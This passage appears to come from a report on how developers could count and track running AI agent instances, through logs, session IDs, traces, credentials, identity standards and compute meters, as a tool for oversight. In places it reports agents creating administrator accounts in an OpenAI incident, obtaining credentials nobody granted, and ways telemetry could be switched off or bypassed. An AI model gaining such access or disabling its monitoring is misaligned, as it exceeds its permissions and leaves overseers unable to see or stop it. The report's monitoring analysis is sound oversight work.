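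Both companies almost certainly keep the token totals, because they have to bill for tokens. An operator could use these totals to estimate the average number of requests in progress for a zero-retention customer. If the customer's requests generate 1.8 million tokens in a minute, at 30 tokens per second each, they take a combined 60,000 seconds, so about 1,000 requests were in progress on average. At 10 tokens per second, which Yuan and colleagues measured on a busier server, the average would be about 3,000.

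Providers are less certain to keep the start and end times of individual requests. They probably do for at least a short time, since engineers need them to investigate faults. But neither company commits in its retention documentation to keeping them for a stated period, and a provider could bill customers from totals alone. Without those times, nobody could reconstruct a peak from last month.

Zero retention interferes more with counting agents. Each request from a typical agent repeats the conversation so far, so comparing the text of requests is one of the easiest ways to tell which came from the same agent. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its existing safety systems for zero-retention customers check each interaction individually, and that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Anthropic introduced 30-day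 retention because, it argued, sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts.

Both companies are now seeking a compromise. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can store activity data in the customer's own cloud account, where automated systems check a rolling window of it and warn the customer. OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system is designed to send OpenAI a narrow safety signal without revealing the prompts and responses behind it.

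These systems are meant to detect misuse, and neither company has presented them as a way to count agents. But a system that can connect one agent's requests to detect an attack could also report how many agents it found. Under the present designs, an investigator who wanted to check that number might have to ask each customer for its logs. Anthropic's batch service does not accept new jobs from organizations that use the zero-retention version of the safeguards, so batch jobs are a partial exception.

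### What developers should keep, and what EU law requires

Most developers can decide how much to log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers (the businesses that put an agent to use) keep complete records of inputs and outputs by default. These records should cover the model and the other parts of the agent, such as filters and the software that calls tools. Each record should include a timestamp, anonymized identifiers for the user and the session, location data, and an identifier for the model or component involved.

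Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep these logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs more investigation. Where an agent can do more harm, for example by making purchases from a user's account, developers could keep the logs for longer from the start. Ezell and colleagues accept that zero-retention agreements may make a full investigation impossible, but suggest that strict rules on who qualifies for these agreements could at least reduce misuse among the customers who have them.

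Their proposal is about finding the causes of an incident, and its logging recommendations don't include a running count of instances. But a developer that followed them could produce one. The timestamps would show which requests were in progress, and the session identifiers would show how many sessions those requests belonged to. An agent waiting for a person would still be hard to classify, because its log would stop just as it would if the agent had finished. Recording an end time for each session would fix this with little extra work.

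The European Union's AI Act has three articles on logging, all of which apply to "high-risk" systems. Such systems include AI that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or serves as a safety component in certain regulated products.

- **Article 12** requires the system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events should help to identify risks and to monitor how the system operates.
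- **Article 19** requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** puts the same six-month minimum on deployers for the logs that they control.

These duties were to begin in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, they apply from August 2, 2028.

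None of the three articles requires a count of running instances. The closest is a rule in Article 12 that remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd, must record the start and end of each use. Someone could use those records to compute how many uses overlapped. Other high-risk systems have no such explicit requirement, so a hiring tool could probably comply with a log of its decisions and errors that didn't show how many copies were running at once.

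The articles also don't cover most of the activity a developer would want to count. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful, so a coding agent that runs thousands of sub-agents would normally fall outside these rules. A company that builds a high-risk product on somebody else's model can't rely on the model developer's logs to meet the six-month minimum and would need to keep its own. OpenAI, for instance, normally keeps its abuse monitoring logs for no more than 30 days.

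## Joining requests into agent sessions and sub-agents

Harnesses such as Codex resend the conversation history with every request, so the model server doesn't need to store earlier requests. Engineers call this a stateless interface. The developer therefore receives separate requests with nothing to show which agent sent each one.

A provider that stores prompts can try to identify which requests belong together by comparing their text. For each new request, it can search for an earlier request whose text, followed by its answer, matches the start of the new one. A similar search might find a sub-agent's parent, because the parent's output contains the task it assigned, and the sub-agent's first request should contain the same words.

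Matching requests by their text can fail in several ways. If the harness shortens a long conversation, the next request no longer begins with the old text. The harness may also reword a task before passing it to a sub-agent, so the texts no longer match. Sometimes two requests continue the same earlier one, and the provider can't tell whether the customer's software retried a step or split the work between two agents. For customers with zero data retention, the provider has no earlier text to search.

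### What Anthropic could and couldn't observe

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use agents, reports that its researchers have no reliable way to connect separate requests to Anthropic's public API into sessions. They could do so for Claude Code because Anthropic makes the harness as well as the model.

For Claude Code, the researchers could follow an agent from start to finish. One of their analyses used 500,000 interactive sessions and measured the length of turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. They also found that users who had run around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced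 users did so in about 9%.

On the public API, which has thousands of customers, the researchers had to study each tool call by itself. They took a random sample of 998,481 calls and had Claude classify each one from its context. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

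These are percentages of tool calls, and the percentages of agents could be very different. Suppose one supervised agent makes 730 calls and 270 unsupervised agents make one call each. A person is then involved in 73% of the calls but supervises fewer than 1% of the agents. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives too much weight to agents that make many calls. The researchers also couldn't tell whether financial trades Claude ordered went through, and they believe many apparent data thefts were tests.

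Even for Claude Code, the study doesn't report how many agents were working at once. Anthropic could presumably calculate this with Little's law, but outsiders can't because the post gives the median turn length but not the average or the number of turns. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, so the company has continued to use session-level records for its own product.

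### Session identifiers

The harness can remove most of the guesswork because it tracks which requests belong to each agent. When a session starts, the harness creates a random identifier and attaches it to every request or log entry. Anyone who holds the records can then group them by identifier and count the groups.

The identifier has to reach whoever is counting. If the harness writes it only to the customer's own monitoring system, the developer can't use it to join the requests in its log.

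A developer also has to trust the customer's software to assign session identifiers correctly. A customer could reuse one identifier for all its agents or create a new one for every request, and the developer would have little data to check the identifiers against. Most customers have no reason to do this, but somebody trying to hide a large operation does. Session identifiers are therefore much better for counting ordinary use than for finding misuse.

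### How an agent starts a sub-agent

One session can contain many agents. In Claude Code, an agent starts a sub-agent roughly as follows:

1. The model's output includes a call to the Agent tool (Task in older versions), with a description of the work.
2. The harness sets up a new context for the sub-agent that contains the description.
3. The harness runs a second loop, in which it sends the sub-agent's requests to the model and carries out its tool calls.
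4. The sub-agent's answer goes back to the parent as the result of the tool call, and the parent continues.

At the API, the sub-agent's requests look much like any others, and they will often carry the parent's credential. To preserve the connection, the harness can record a trace. A trace consists of spans, and each span records one step, with its start and end times, its own ID and the ID of the span that led to it. Here is an invented trace of one user's prompt:

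| Span | Parent span | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The user's prompt |
| 2 | 1 | Main agent's request to the model |
| 3 | 1 | Main agent's call to the Agent tool |
| 4 | 3 | Sub-agent's first request to the model |
| 5 | 3 | Sub-agent runs a command |
| 6 | 3 | Sub-agent's second request to the model |
| 7 | 1 | Main agent's next request to the model |

Span 5's parent is span 3, and span 3's parent is span 1, so the command came from a sub-agent that the main agent started while working on this prompt. An analyst counts sub-agents by counting calls to the Agent tool. If a sub-agent had started others, their spans would be nested under its own calls to that tool.

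Traces are better for reconstructing the past than for a live count, because tracing software normally sends a span only when the step ends. If a sub-agent has been working for three hours, the spans for its finished requests have already arrived, but the span for the tool call that started it won't arrive until the sub-agent stops. An analyst who wants a live count can look for recent spans whose parent is still missing. But after a crash, the parent span may never arrive, and the sub-agent could look like it's still running until the analyst stops waiting for that span.

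### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open telemetry standard that many software companies support. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets common names for agent operations so that records from different products can be combined. It defines one span for creating an agent and another for invoking one, and lists tool calls as a separate kind of operation.

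Only two fields are required on every agent span, the operation type and the model provider's name. The fields that would help with counting are "conditionally required". Software should include `gen_ai.conversation.id`, which identifies a conversation or session, when it is available, and `gen_ai.agent.id` when it is applicable.

The agent ID may not identify a running agent. The example value begins with "asst_", a prefix that OpenAI used for its Assistants, which were saved configurations. If a thousand people are talking to one company's support agent, all their conversations could carry the same agent ID. Counting invocations could overcount sessions, since a conversation with twelve turns may produce twelve invocation spans. The conversation ID is the closest match to a session.

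Whether a request carries a conversation ID depends on how the customer built the agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends that monitoring software add the ID when it is readily available, for example when the agent framework manages the conversation history or the provider's service stores it. Developers who manage the history themselves may add the ID but don't have to. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, lists a conversation ID as required for its view of agent activity, so its customers have more reason to supply one.

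Products can also differ in what the identifier covers. Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, had its own labels for linking AI requests. One, a thread identifier, was shared by a parent and its sub-agents, so a count of threads would count the whole group as one agent. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* describes the labels as an undocumented convention "with no owner" and proposes replacing them with OpenTelemetry's fields. Until that happens, each monitoring tool needs its own logic for grouping the requests.

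OpenTelemetry marks its agent conventions as in development, so names can still change. Software that uses an older version should stay on it unless the customer asks to switch. The provider field can be wrong because many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, and the monitoring software may not identify whose model is answering. Anyone who combines records from several products has to check which version each one uses and whether its provider field is correct before adding up the numbers.

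### What Claude Code records

Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how customers can collect metrics, events and traces from Claude Code. The customer has to turn this telemetry on and chooses where to send it. Anthropic also has separate operational telemetry of its own. These are the most useful parts of the customer's version for counting:

| Record | What it groups or shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
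| `session.id` | Everything in one session | Included by default, but the customer can remove it |
| `prompt.id` | Events that follow from one prompt | On events, not metrics |
| `query_source` | Whether a request came from the main agent, a sub-agent or a supporting task | On usage metrics and request events |
| `workflow.run_id` | Events from all the agents in one workflow | Newer versions only |
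| Trace spans | Which step started which | Beta, off by default |

A trace in Claude Code covers one prompt, so a session with 30 user prompts normally produces 30 traces, which the session ID links. Anthropic notes that customers can also use this ID to see several calls from their own software as one timeline.

`query_source` can show that sub-agents made requests but not how many sub-agents there were. A label for the type of agent doesn't give the number either. By default, Claude Code replaces most customer-chosen sub-agent names with "custom", so a dozen sub-agents may look identical in the usage figures. The traces are much better for counting sub-agents because they record each one's steps under a particular tool call.

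Claude Code also counts session starts. The count includes each time somebody opens the dashboard that lists agents, although the dashboard isn't an agent. Anthropic labels these starts so that customers can filter them out.

When tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's API, each request includes a header with the trace's details. Anthropic's servers return their own header, which lets the customer connect its trace to the server's. In principle, this would also help Anthropic link requests from one prompt, but only for customers who had turned on a beta feature.

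### One session with 17 agents

Suppose an engineer asks a main agent to check a large program for bugs. The main agent starts 4 sub-agents, one for each part of the program, and each of these starts 3 more. Two agents in the bottom layer fail, and their parents restart them with new contexts.

There are 1 + 4 + 12 = 17 agents if a replacement counts as the same agent, but 19 transcripts, because each failed attempt also has one. At a given moment, the main agent and the 4 agents below it might all be waiting for their sub-agents. Of the 12 agents in the bottom layer, 6 might be running commands while the other 6 have requests in progress.

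| What somebody counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Accounts | 1 |
| Root sessions | 1 |
| Agents | 17 |
| Transcripts | 19 |
| Requests in progress | 6 |

A developer that wants to stop the work should probably use 17. An investigator should use 19, because a failed sub-agent may have changed something before it failed. If an instance is defined as a context window and an initial user, the number of instances is also 19.

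A complete trace would contain 18 calls to the Agent tool, 4 by the main agent and 14 by the agents below it. Adding the main agent gives 19. To reach 17, the analyst has to recognize that two of the calls repeated earlier ones. Claude Code can mark a failed step as an error, which helps, but it hides the inputs to each tool call by default. Without them, it is hard to tell a second attempt at one task from a first attempt at another.

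The harness may also retry a single request without restarting the agent. Claude Code records these attempts inside the span for that request, so they don't add sub-agents to the trace.

### Scale

Kimi K2.5 has an advertised limit of 100 sub-agents, so a count of sessions can miss many agents. Suppose a service has 10,000 open sessions, and 100 of them are running 100 sub-agents each. The sub-agents add another 10,000 agents, for a total of 20,000. If the operator sampled 50 sessions at random to estimate the average number of agents per session, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them had sub-agents.

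In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, into Rust. He ran about 50 Claude Code workflows over 11 days in May. At the peak, one engineer was in charge of 64 agents, split evenly across four simultaneous workflows.

The total number of agents started was much higher than the number active at once. In a trial on three files, each file had one agent to translate it, two to look for mistakes and one to apply the corrections. Sumner then ran the process on all 1,448 files. If every file again had four new agents, this stage alone used 5,792, and later stages used more to fix errors and failed tests. Sumner doesn't give a total, so this estimate is rough.

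The work took 690 million output tokens over 11 days, an average of about 730 per second. Assuming each request produced 30 tokens per second, about 24 requests were in progress on average. An average well below 64 would make sense, since agents had to run tools and wait for one another, and Sumner wasn't always running at the peak.

The project also shows why somebody might need to identify individual sub-agents. About two minutes into the first attempt to translate every file, one agent ran a command that set aside unsaved changes, and another ran the command that restores them. Then an agent ran a command that discards changes. The agents were interfering with one another's work. A session identifier could have shown that all these commands came from Sumner's project, but he already knew that. To find the agent that ran a particular command, he would have needed a trace or the separate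 transcripts. He solved the problem by forbidding such commands, then divided the work among four copies of the code to speed it up.

### Where the links break

**Context resets.** Claude Code continues the same session after it shortens a long conversation. When a user runs the `/clear` command, the session gets a new identifier even though the program keeps running. Somebody who clears the context between five tasks will therefore appear to have run five sessions.

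When a user resumes a session, Claude Code adds another start to its session counter, so one session resumed three times counts as four starts. Anthropic says that a resumed session keeps its identifier unless the user forks it, which splits off a new version. After a fork, two agents can share the same early history under different identifiers, so an analyst who doesn't know about the fork might count the early work twice.

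Resuming a session can also add to an old trace, even one that looked complete days earlier. If a customer's own check postpones a tool call, Claude Code saves the details of the trace and attaches the call to that trace when the session resumes.

A scheduled script that starts Claude Code every night creates a new session each time, and nothing necessarily connects one night's work to the next. The script can pass Claude Code the details of a trace, which Claude Code will join when it runs without a user. Without that shared trace, a month of work on one project looks like 30 unrelated sessions. Claude Code also logs a "user prompt" for turns it starts on its own, so the entry doesn't prove that a person was there.

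An agent can launch another copy of Claude Code with an ordinary command, as a script would. If tracing is on, the new copy receives the parent's trace details. However, Claude Code doesn't pass on the settings that determine where to send telemetry. If the customer set these only for the parent, the second agent could run without sending telemetry to anyone. An administrator could avoid this by applying the settings to the whole machine.

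**Other vendors' models.** A main agent that runs on Claude might give part of its task to a sub-agent that runs on GPT. Anthropic would receive the main agent's requests and OpenAI would receive the sub-agent's, so neither company could see the whole tree of agents from its own logs. The harness could record all of it, but it may belong to a customer who doesn't share its records with either company.

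Even when every agent runs on Claude, Claude Code doesn't always send the trace header that links it to Anthropic's servers. It omits the header when it uses a third-party provider. It also omits it by default when requests go through the customer's own proxy, because some proxies reject headers they don't recognize.

Telemetry may cover only some of the products a company uses without the administrator realizing it. The central settings that configure Claude Code don't apply to Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work) or to the Claude agents that people summon in a shared Slack channel. Both need separate configuration. The Slack agents also act under the organization's shared identity, so user fields don't reliably show who asked for the work.

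Telemetry can stop without anyone intending it. If a customer uses a script to supply login details for its monitoring system and the script fails during a session, the system receives nothing from that session until the script works again. A settings file in a project's folder can also turn off a type of telemetry, unless the administrator has locked that setting, so an agent with permission to edit the file could turn off that telemetry for later sessions.

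Customers who write their own harness may not send any telemetry. Sumner says he would have had to write his own harness if Claude Code hadn't offered workflows. In that case, Anthropic could have received the same requests from the same 64 agents without any session identifiers.

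## Recording what each instance is permitted to do

Two agents can look identical in a session log even if one can only read a calendar and the other can delete a company's customer records. A developer that finds 10,000 open sessions during an incident will want to stop the most dangerous ones first, so it needs to know what each agent can do. That depends on the tools in the agent's harness, the credentials it holds, and the access rules of every service it can reach, and different systems record each of these.

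### Tools, credentials and access rules

Suppose an agent helps a finance department with invoices. Its harness has a list of tools, such as "find invoice" and "delete invoice", and carries out a tool call only if the tool is on the list. The harness also needs a credential to reach the invoice database, and the database's own rules determine what the holder of that credential may do.

| Action | Tool in the harness? | Credential? | Allowed by the service's rules? | Result |
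|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeds |
| Delete an invoice | Yes | Yes | No | The database refuses |
| Pay a supplier | Yes | No | Yes, with a credential | Fails unless the agent gets a credential |
| Email a customer | No | Yes | Yes | Fails unless another tool can do it |

Many agents have a tool that runs any command on a computer. If this agent had one, it could send the email with a few lines of code, so its tool list would hardly limit it.

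The tool list can also change during a session. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, describes the Model Context Protocol, which lets agents discover and use outside tools and data. A harness that saves the list only at the start of a session will miss any tools the agent discovers later.

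Users can also grant permissions while an agent is running, by approving an action when the agent asks. @IT (2026), a Japanese technology site, reports NIST's warning that people who get too many of these requests may start approving them without reading them. A logged approval therefore shows that the agent had permission, but it is weak evidence that anyone considered the risk.

No single record lists everything an instance is permitted to do, because its permissions are set in different systems, often run by different companies. The harness may run on a customer's laptop, the customer's login system may issue the credentials, and each outside service sets its own rules. Even a developer that hosts the harness wouldn't normally have a copy of the rules in a customer's database.

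Those rules can change without any change to the agent. If an administrator gives the "finance" group permission to approve payments starting at 3:00, and the agent's account is in that group, the agent gains the permission at 3:00 too. An investigator therefore needs the rules that applied at the time of an incident, which a service can't provide if it stores only its current rules.

### Permissions granted, used and obtained

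Suppose the invoice agent has 600 sessions open at noon, and some teams have connected theirs to a payment service. An investigator wants to know how many of the 600 could pay a supplier, and collects these figures:

- 40 sessions have a payment tool.
- 55 sessions hold a token for the payment service.
- 50 of those tokens allow payments, and the other five only allow the agent to look up balances.
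- 32 sessions have both a payment tool and a token that allows payments.
- 6 sessions made a payment that day.

Thirty-two sessions could pay a supplier if the agents can use only the tools on their lists, and 50 could if the agents can run any command. The payment service's log is the best record of permissions used, but an investigator who relied on it alone would find only 6 of the 50 sessions that could have paid.

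Agents can also obtain permissions that nobody meant to give them, for example by finding a password in a file or creating a new account for themselves. These permissions won't be in the company's list of what it granted, but a service's log may show actions by an account or token that the company never assigned to an agent.

In its August 2026 report on an incident in its research systems, OpenAI said responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. A list of the permissions OpenAI had deliberately granted wouldn't have included these accounts. The number of accounts can't be used to determine how many agents were involved, because one agent can create several accounts and several agents can share one. An account can also outlast the session that created it, so stopping an agent doesn't necessarily remove the access it obtained.

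A forged token is harder to notice than a new account. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which people, not AI agents, used a stolen signing key to forge tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. A service accepts a well-forged token as genuine, but the login system has no record of issuing it. A company can look for forgeries by comparing the tokens its services accepted with the tokens it issued, provided it logs an identifier for each token in both places.

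### Shared and borrowed credentials

Even a complete log of permissions used may not show which agent used them. According to OpenAI's report, many of its research workloads shared one credential, by design, for an internal package repository (a server that supplies software packages). If 500 workloads download packages with the same credential, the repository's log records all the downloads under one user. Other details, such as network addresses, might have distinguished some of the workloads. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July.

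Sharing a credential gives engineers only one secret to set up and replace, and identifying each requester may not seem important for a service that only distributes standard software. But if one workload misbehaves, revoking the shared credential cuts off all 500 workloads.

Agents that use a person's credential cause a similar problem. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that a log may show that an employee's account opened a system without showing whether the employee or an agent did it. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's login also gets all of that person's access by default, and @IT reports NIST's concern that such agents are hard to track in a central register.

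The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own identity. How much that helps with counting depends on whether each design, deployment or run gets its own identity.

### Short-lived workload identities

Companies already give identities to ordinary programs. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for doing so, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Booth and colleagues list both as one way to identify agents. With SPIRE, an operator would set up the invoice agent roughly as follows:

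1. The operator registers a name, such as `spiffe://example.com/finance/invoice-agent`, and the properties a program must have to receive it. These might include the account it runs under and the cluster it runs on.
2. When the program starts, it asks a SPIRE process on the same machine for an identity.
3. SPIRE checks the program's properties with the operating system or the cluster software.
4. If they match, SPIRE gives the program a certificate with that name, which by default lasts an hour.
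5. SPIRE renews the certificate about halfway through its life, for as long as the program runs.

A stolen certificate soon stops working, and nobody has to store a permanent password in a settings file. But every program with the same properties gets the same name. If the operator runs five copies of the harness to handle demand, all five are named `invoice-agent`, so the name identifies the deployment rather than a single copy.

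The operator could register a separate name for every session. This works if each agent runs in its own container, because SPIRE can distinguish between containers. If one harness process handles 40 sessions, SPIRE can't give them different identities because they all run in the same process.

### Tokens that name the acting party

OAuth is the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to use your calendar. The app then gets a token that lets it act for you within set limits. A 2020 extension, RFC 8693, covers how one program passes that authority to another.

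Say an employee named Maria authorizes an office assistant, which starts an invoice checker to do part of the work. The checker sends the authorization server (the system that issues tokens) two tokens, one that represents Maria's authority and one that proves the checker's own identity. The server replies with a new token, which might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
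  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outer `sub` is the person whose authority the agents are using. The first `act` (for "actor") identifies the program that is acting now, and the `act` inside it identifies the program that acted before. A service that logs the whole token can later show that the invoice checker read a file for Maria and that the office assistant had given the checker the job. Under the standard, services are to base access decisions on Maria and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only.

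The `act` field is optional. If the server issues a token that names only Maria, which the standard calls impersonation, the service's log looks the same as if she had done the work herself. The chain is also incomplete if the office assistant passes its own token to the checker, because the authorization server has no record of the second agent.

Even a complete chain may not identify a single run. If "invoice-checker" is the name of a program, a hundred invoice checkers working for Maria would have a hundred tokens with the same names in them. The issuer can add a session identifier, but RFC 8693 doesn't require one. Counting tokens doesn't work either, because an agent that runs for eight hours and uses five services, with a separate one-hour token for each, will use about 40.

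### Agent directories

Microsoft Entra is a directory that many companies use to manage employees' accounts, and Entra Agent ID extends it to agents. A developer creates a blueprint, a template for one kind of agent, and then creates agent identities from it. Administrators can give each identity its own permissions, name a person responsible for it, and disable it without affecting the others.

The blueprint identifies a design, while an agent identity usually identifies a deployed agent, which may be serving many users at once. A company could create an identity for each run and delete it afterwards, but a directory entry is most useful for something administrators expect to manage for weeks or months.

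To compare these schemes, suppose the company runs its invoice agent in three regions, with five copies of the harness in each. At noon, each copy has 40 sessions open, or 600 in total, and each session holds tokens for two services.

| What somebody counts | What it identifies | Number at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Entra blueprints | A design | 1 |
| Entra agent identities, one per region | A deployment | 3 |
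| SPIFFE names, one per region | A deployment | 3 |
| Unexpired SPIFFE certificates | A copy of the harness, usually twice because renewals overlap | 30 |
| Unexpired tokens with an `act` field | One session's access to one service | 1,200 |
| Sessions | A single run | 600 |

None of the identity schemes gives a count of 600 unless the company issues one identity per session, but they are still useful for checking permissions. If all 200 sessions in one region share an identity, a developer can look up what that identity may do and know that it applies to all 200. However, the shared identity makes it hard to restrict just one of those sessions.

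### Limiting and revoking delegated authority

An agent that delegates work shouldn't be able to hand over more authority than it has. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November 2026, describes cryptographic methods that let each agent in a chain narrow the permissions it passes on but not expand them. The survey also covers Bounded Agents, a system that tracks a session's history and budget so that it can refuse forbidden combinations of actions. It might let an agent read customer files or send email outside the company, but not both. Under such a rule, an agent's permissions depend on what it has already done, so a list made at the start of the session would be out of date.

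Revocation is complicated when several people have authorized the same agent. VERA, another system in the survey, treats delegation as a network and lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent path of authorization remains valid. If Maria and her colleague Tom have both authorized an agent, removing Maria's authorization doesn't stop it from working for Tom. This is sensible in normal use, but anyone trying to shut the agent down has to find and revoke every path.

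Agents can also exceed a limit by acting at the same time. If two agents share a $10,000 budget and both check it before either has spent anything, each could spend $8,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes reserving the money before issuing a credential that works for only one transaction. The system would check each transaction against a versioned record of who holds what authority, which would also help investigators find out what an agent was allowed to do at a given time. Counting these credentials would give the number of transactions, not the number of agents.

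### An ID for every instance

Chan and colleagues' *IDs for AI Systems* is the best-known proposal for identifying individual runs. Under the basic version, the company that runs an AI system would give each instance a two-part ID, `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. All instances of a system share the first part, and the second is unique to each instance. Since the paper defines an instance as roughly a chat session, counting these IDs would come close to counting sessions.

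An instance's ID would carry or link to other information. The suggested starting points are the system's documentation, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The instance would send its ID with each request to an outside service.

In one scenario, an agent malfunctions and spams discussion forums and overloads websites. Each site can block the agent's access token, but the agent can move on to other sites, which can't use that token to recognize it. If the agent has an ID, several sites can report it under that ID to the company that runs it, which can then investigate and shut it down.

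In another example, a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and the agent starts sub-agents through several AI companies. The telephone service records each sub-agent's ID, and investigators follow the links from those IDs back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses instead, so the IDs might only save time.

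Companies wouldn't be able to issue an ID to every instance. They can easily create an ID when a user clicks "new chat", and Chan and colleagues suggest that a saved session should keep its ID when the user reopens it. But a user can copy the text of one session into another, which breaks the link between them. A user can also write software that combines the outputs of two instances into a new system, and the company would know about the two instances but not the new system.

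An ID is also useful only if others can trust it. Somebody could alter an ID on its way to a service, invent one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures and encrypted connections help with altered and invented IDs. To stop people from reusing a genuine ID, the company has to tie it to the agent's output. For this, Chan and colleagues point to existing methods for labeling the origin of images and other content.

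An agent's ID doesn't by itself prove what the agent may do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues that an outside service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for the action. The paper proposes building on existing login systems, so that authorizing an agent would work much like authorizing a calendar app does now.

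### Privacy, cost and voluntary adoption

One objection is that IDs would make people easier to track. Even if an ID is random and names no one, services could combine their records of a long-running assistant and learn a lot about its user, much as advertisers do with cookies. The company that runs the agent may also keep a database linking IDs to accounts, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. Chan and colleagues suggest showing each party only the information it needs and identifying users only for high-stakes uses.

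Another option is to give each service a different ID for the same agent, as some login systems already do for people. The company that runs the agent could still match the IDs and count the agent once. The services couldn't compare them, which protects the user but also stops the services from warning one another about a particular agent.

IDs would also be a burden, particularly for people who run their own models and have no company to issue an ID. If services require IDs, these people could lose access or have to switch to a commercial provider. Chan and colleagues propose a free, automated service to issue IDs, modeled on Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites use for secure connections. They also recommend only limited experiments for now, in areas such as large payments and contacting people, and say that agents without IDs should still be able to use services.

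Voluntary adoption is the harder problem if the aim is a complete count because, as with session identifiers, people who plan to misuse an agent have the most reason not to cooperate. Chan and colleagues reply that services can make it inconvenient to go without an ID, for example by limiting how many requests an agent without one can make, and that governments could require banks to ask for IDs. They compare this with secure web connections, which became normal after browsers began to warn people about sites without them.

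The comparison works better for ordinary businesses than for criminals. A shop wants customers to trust its website, but a scammer's agent may only need to reach a few services that don't check IDs. People could also lend their IDs to others. A service that recorded which requests came without IDs could at least measure how much activity the count misses.

### NIST's work on agent identity in 2026

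NIST has not settled what an agent's identity should refer to. In a February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues asked whether the information in an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. Counting identities would give the number of deployed agents if identities were fixed, but a number much closer to the number of runs if each task had its own identity.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Respondents disagreed about whether to adapt existing standards or replace them, though Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that more favored adapting them. @IT's account of NIST's August post mentions several candidates, including SPIFFE, OAuth and Transaction Tokens, a draft standard whose tokens carry details of the original authorization through a chain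 of services. The post also describes a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves before the agent starts. A saved flight plan would be a convenient record of what one run was supposed to do.

In October, NIST published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarizes them, every agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record of its actions that it can't alter. An organization that followed these principles and issued a new identity for each run could count its agents and look up their permissions in one place. If it issued one identity per deployment,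 it would still need session logs to distinguish individual runs.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten. It plans demonstrations and a practical guide, but in November 2026 its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use for AI.) The February paper also deferred agents from untrusted outside sources to possible later work, so the first demonstrations may not help a service that receives requests from a stranger's agent.

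## Estimating instances from compute use

An agent that bypasses the gateway, sends no session identifier and uses somebody else's credential still needs chips to run on. A developer can therefore check its other records against its compute meters, which measure how much hardware is in use. The meters are fairly good evidence that something is running, but estimating the number of instances from them requires several assumptions, which can change the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more.

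### What the meters record

| Measurement | Who usually records it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours allocated | The scheduler, or a cloud provider's billing system | At the start and end of each allocation |
| Utilization, memory, power and data traffic of each chip | Software that reads the chip's built-in counters | About once a second, or faster |
| Power drawn by a rack or a building | A meter on the supply cable | Up to about ten times a second |

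Allocation records are usually more complete than request logs. A scheduler has to track which chips are free in order to assign them, so a researcher who loads a model on a shared cluster with a private script still leaves an entry, even though the gateway has no record of it. But the entry may show only that one account has held 64 chips since Tuesday. It might not name the model, and it looks the same whether the chips are serving 5,000 requests or none.

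Even allocation records have gaps. Someone with chips allocated to one project can load a different model on them without creating a new entry, and a test server that the scheduler doesn't manage has no entry.

The chip's own counters add limited information. Utilization is often near 100% whatever the load. Memory readings also change little, because serving software commonly reserves space for the KV cache when it starts. Power draw rises with the amount of work, but it also depends on the model and the chip.

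### From tokens to requests

The most useful thing to know is how many output tokens the chips generate. If they produce 1 million tokens per second and each request receives 20 per second, then 50,000 requests are generating at once:

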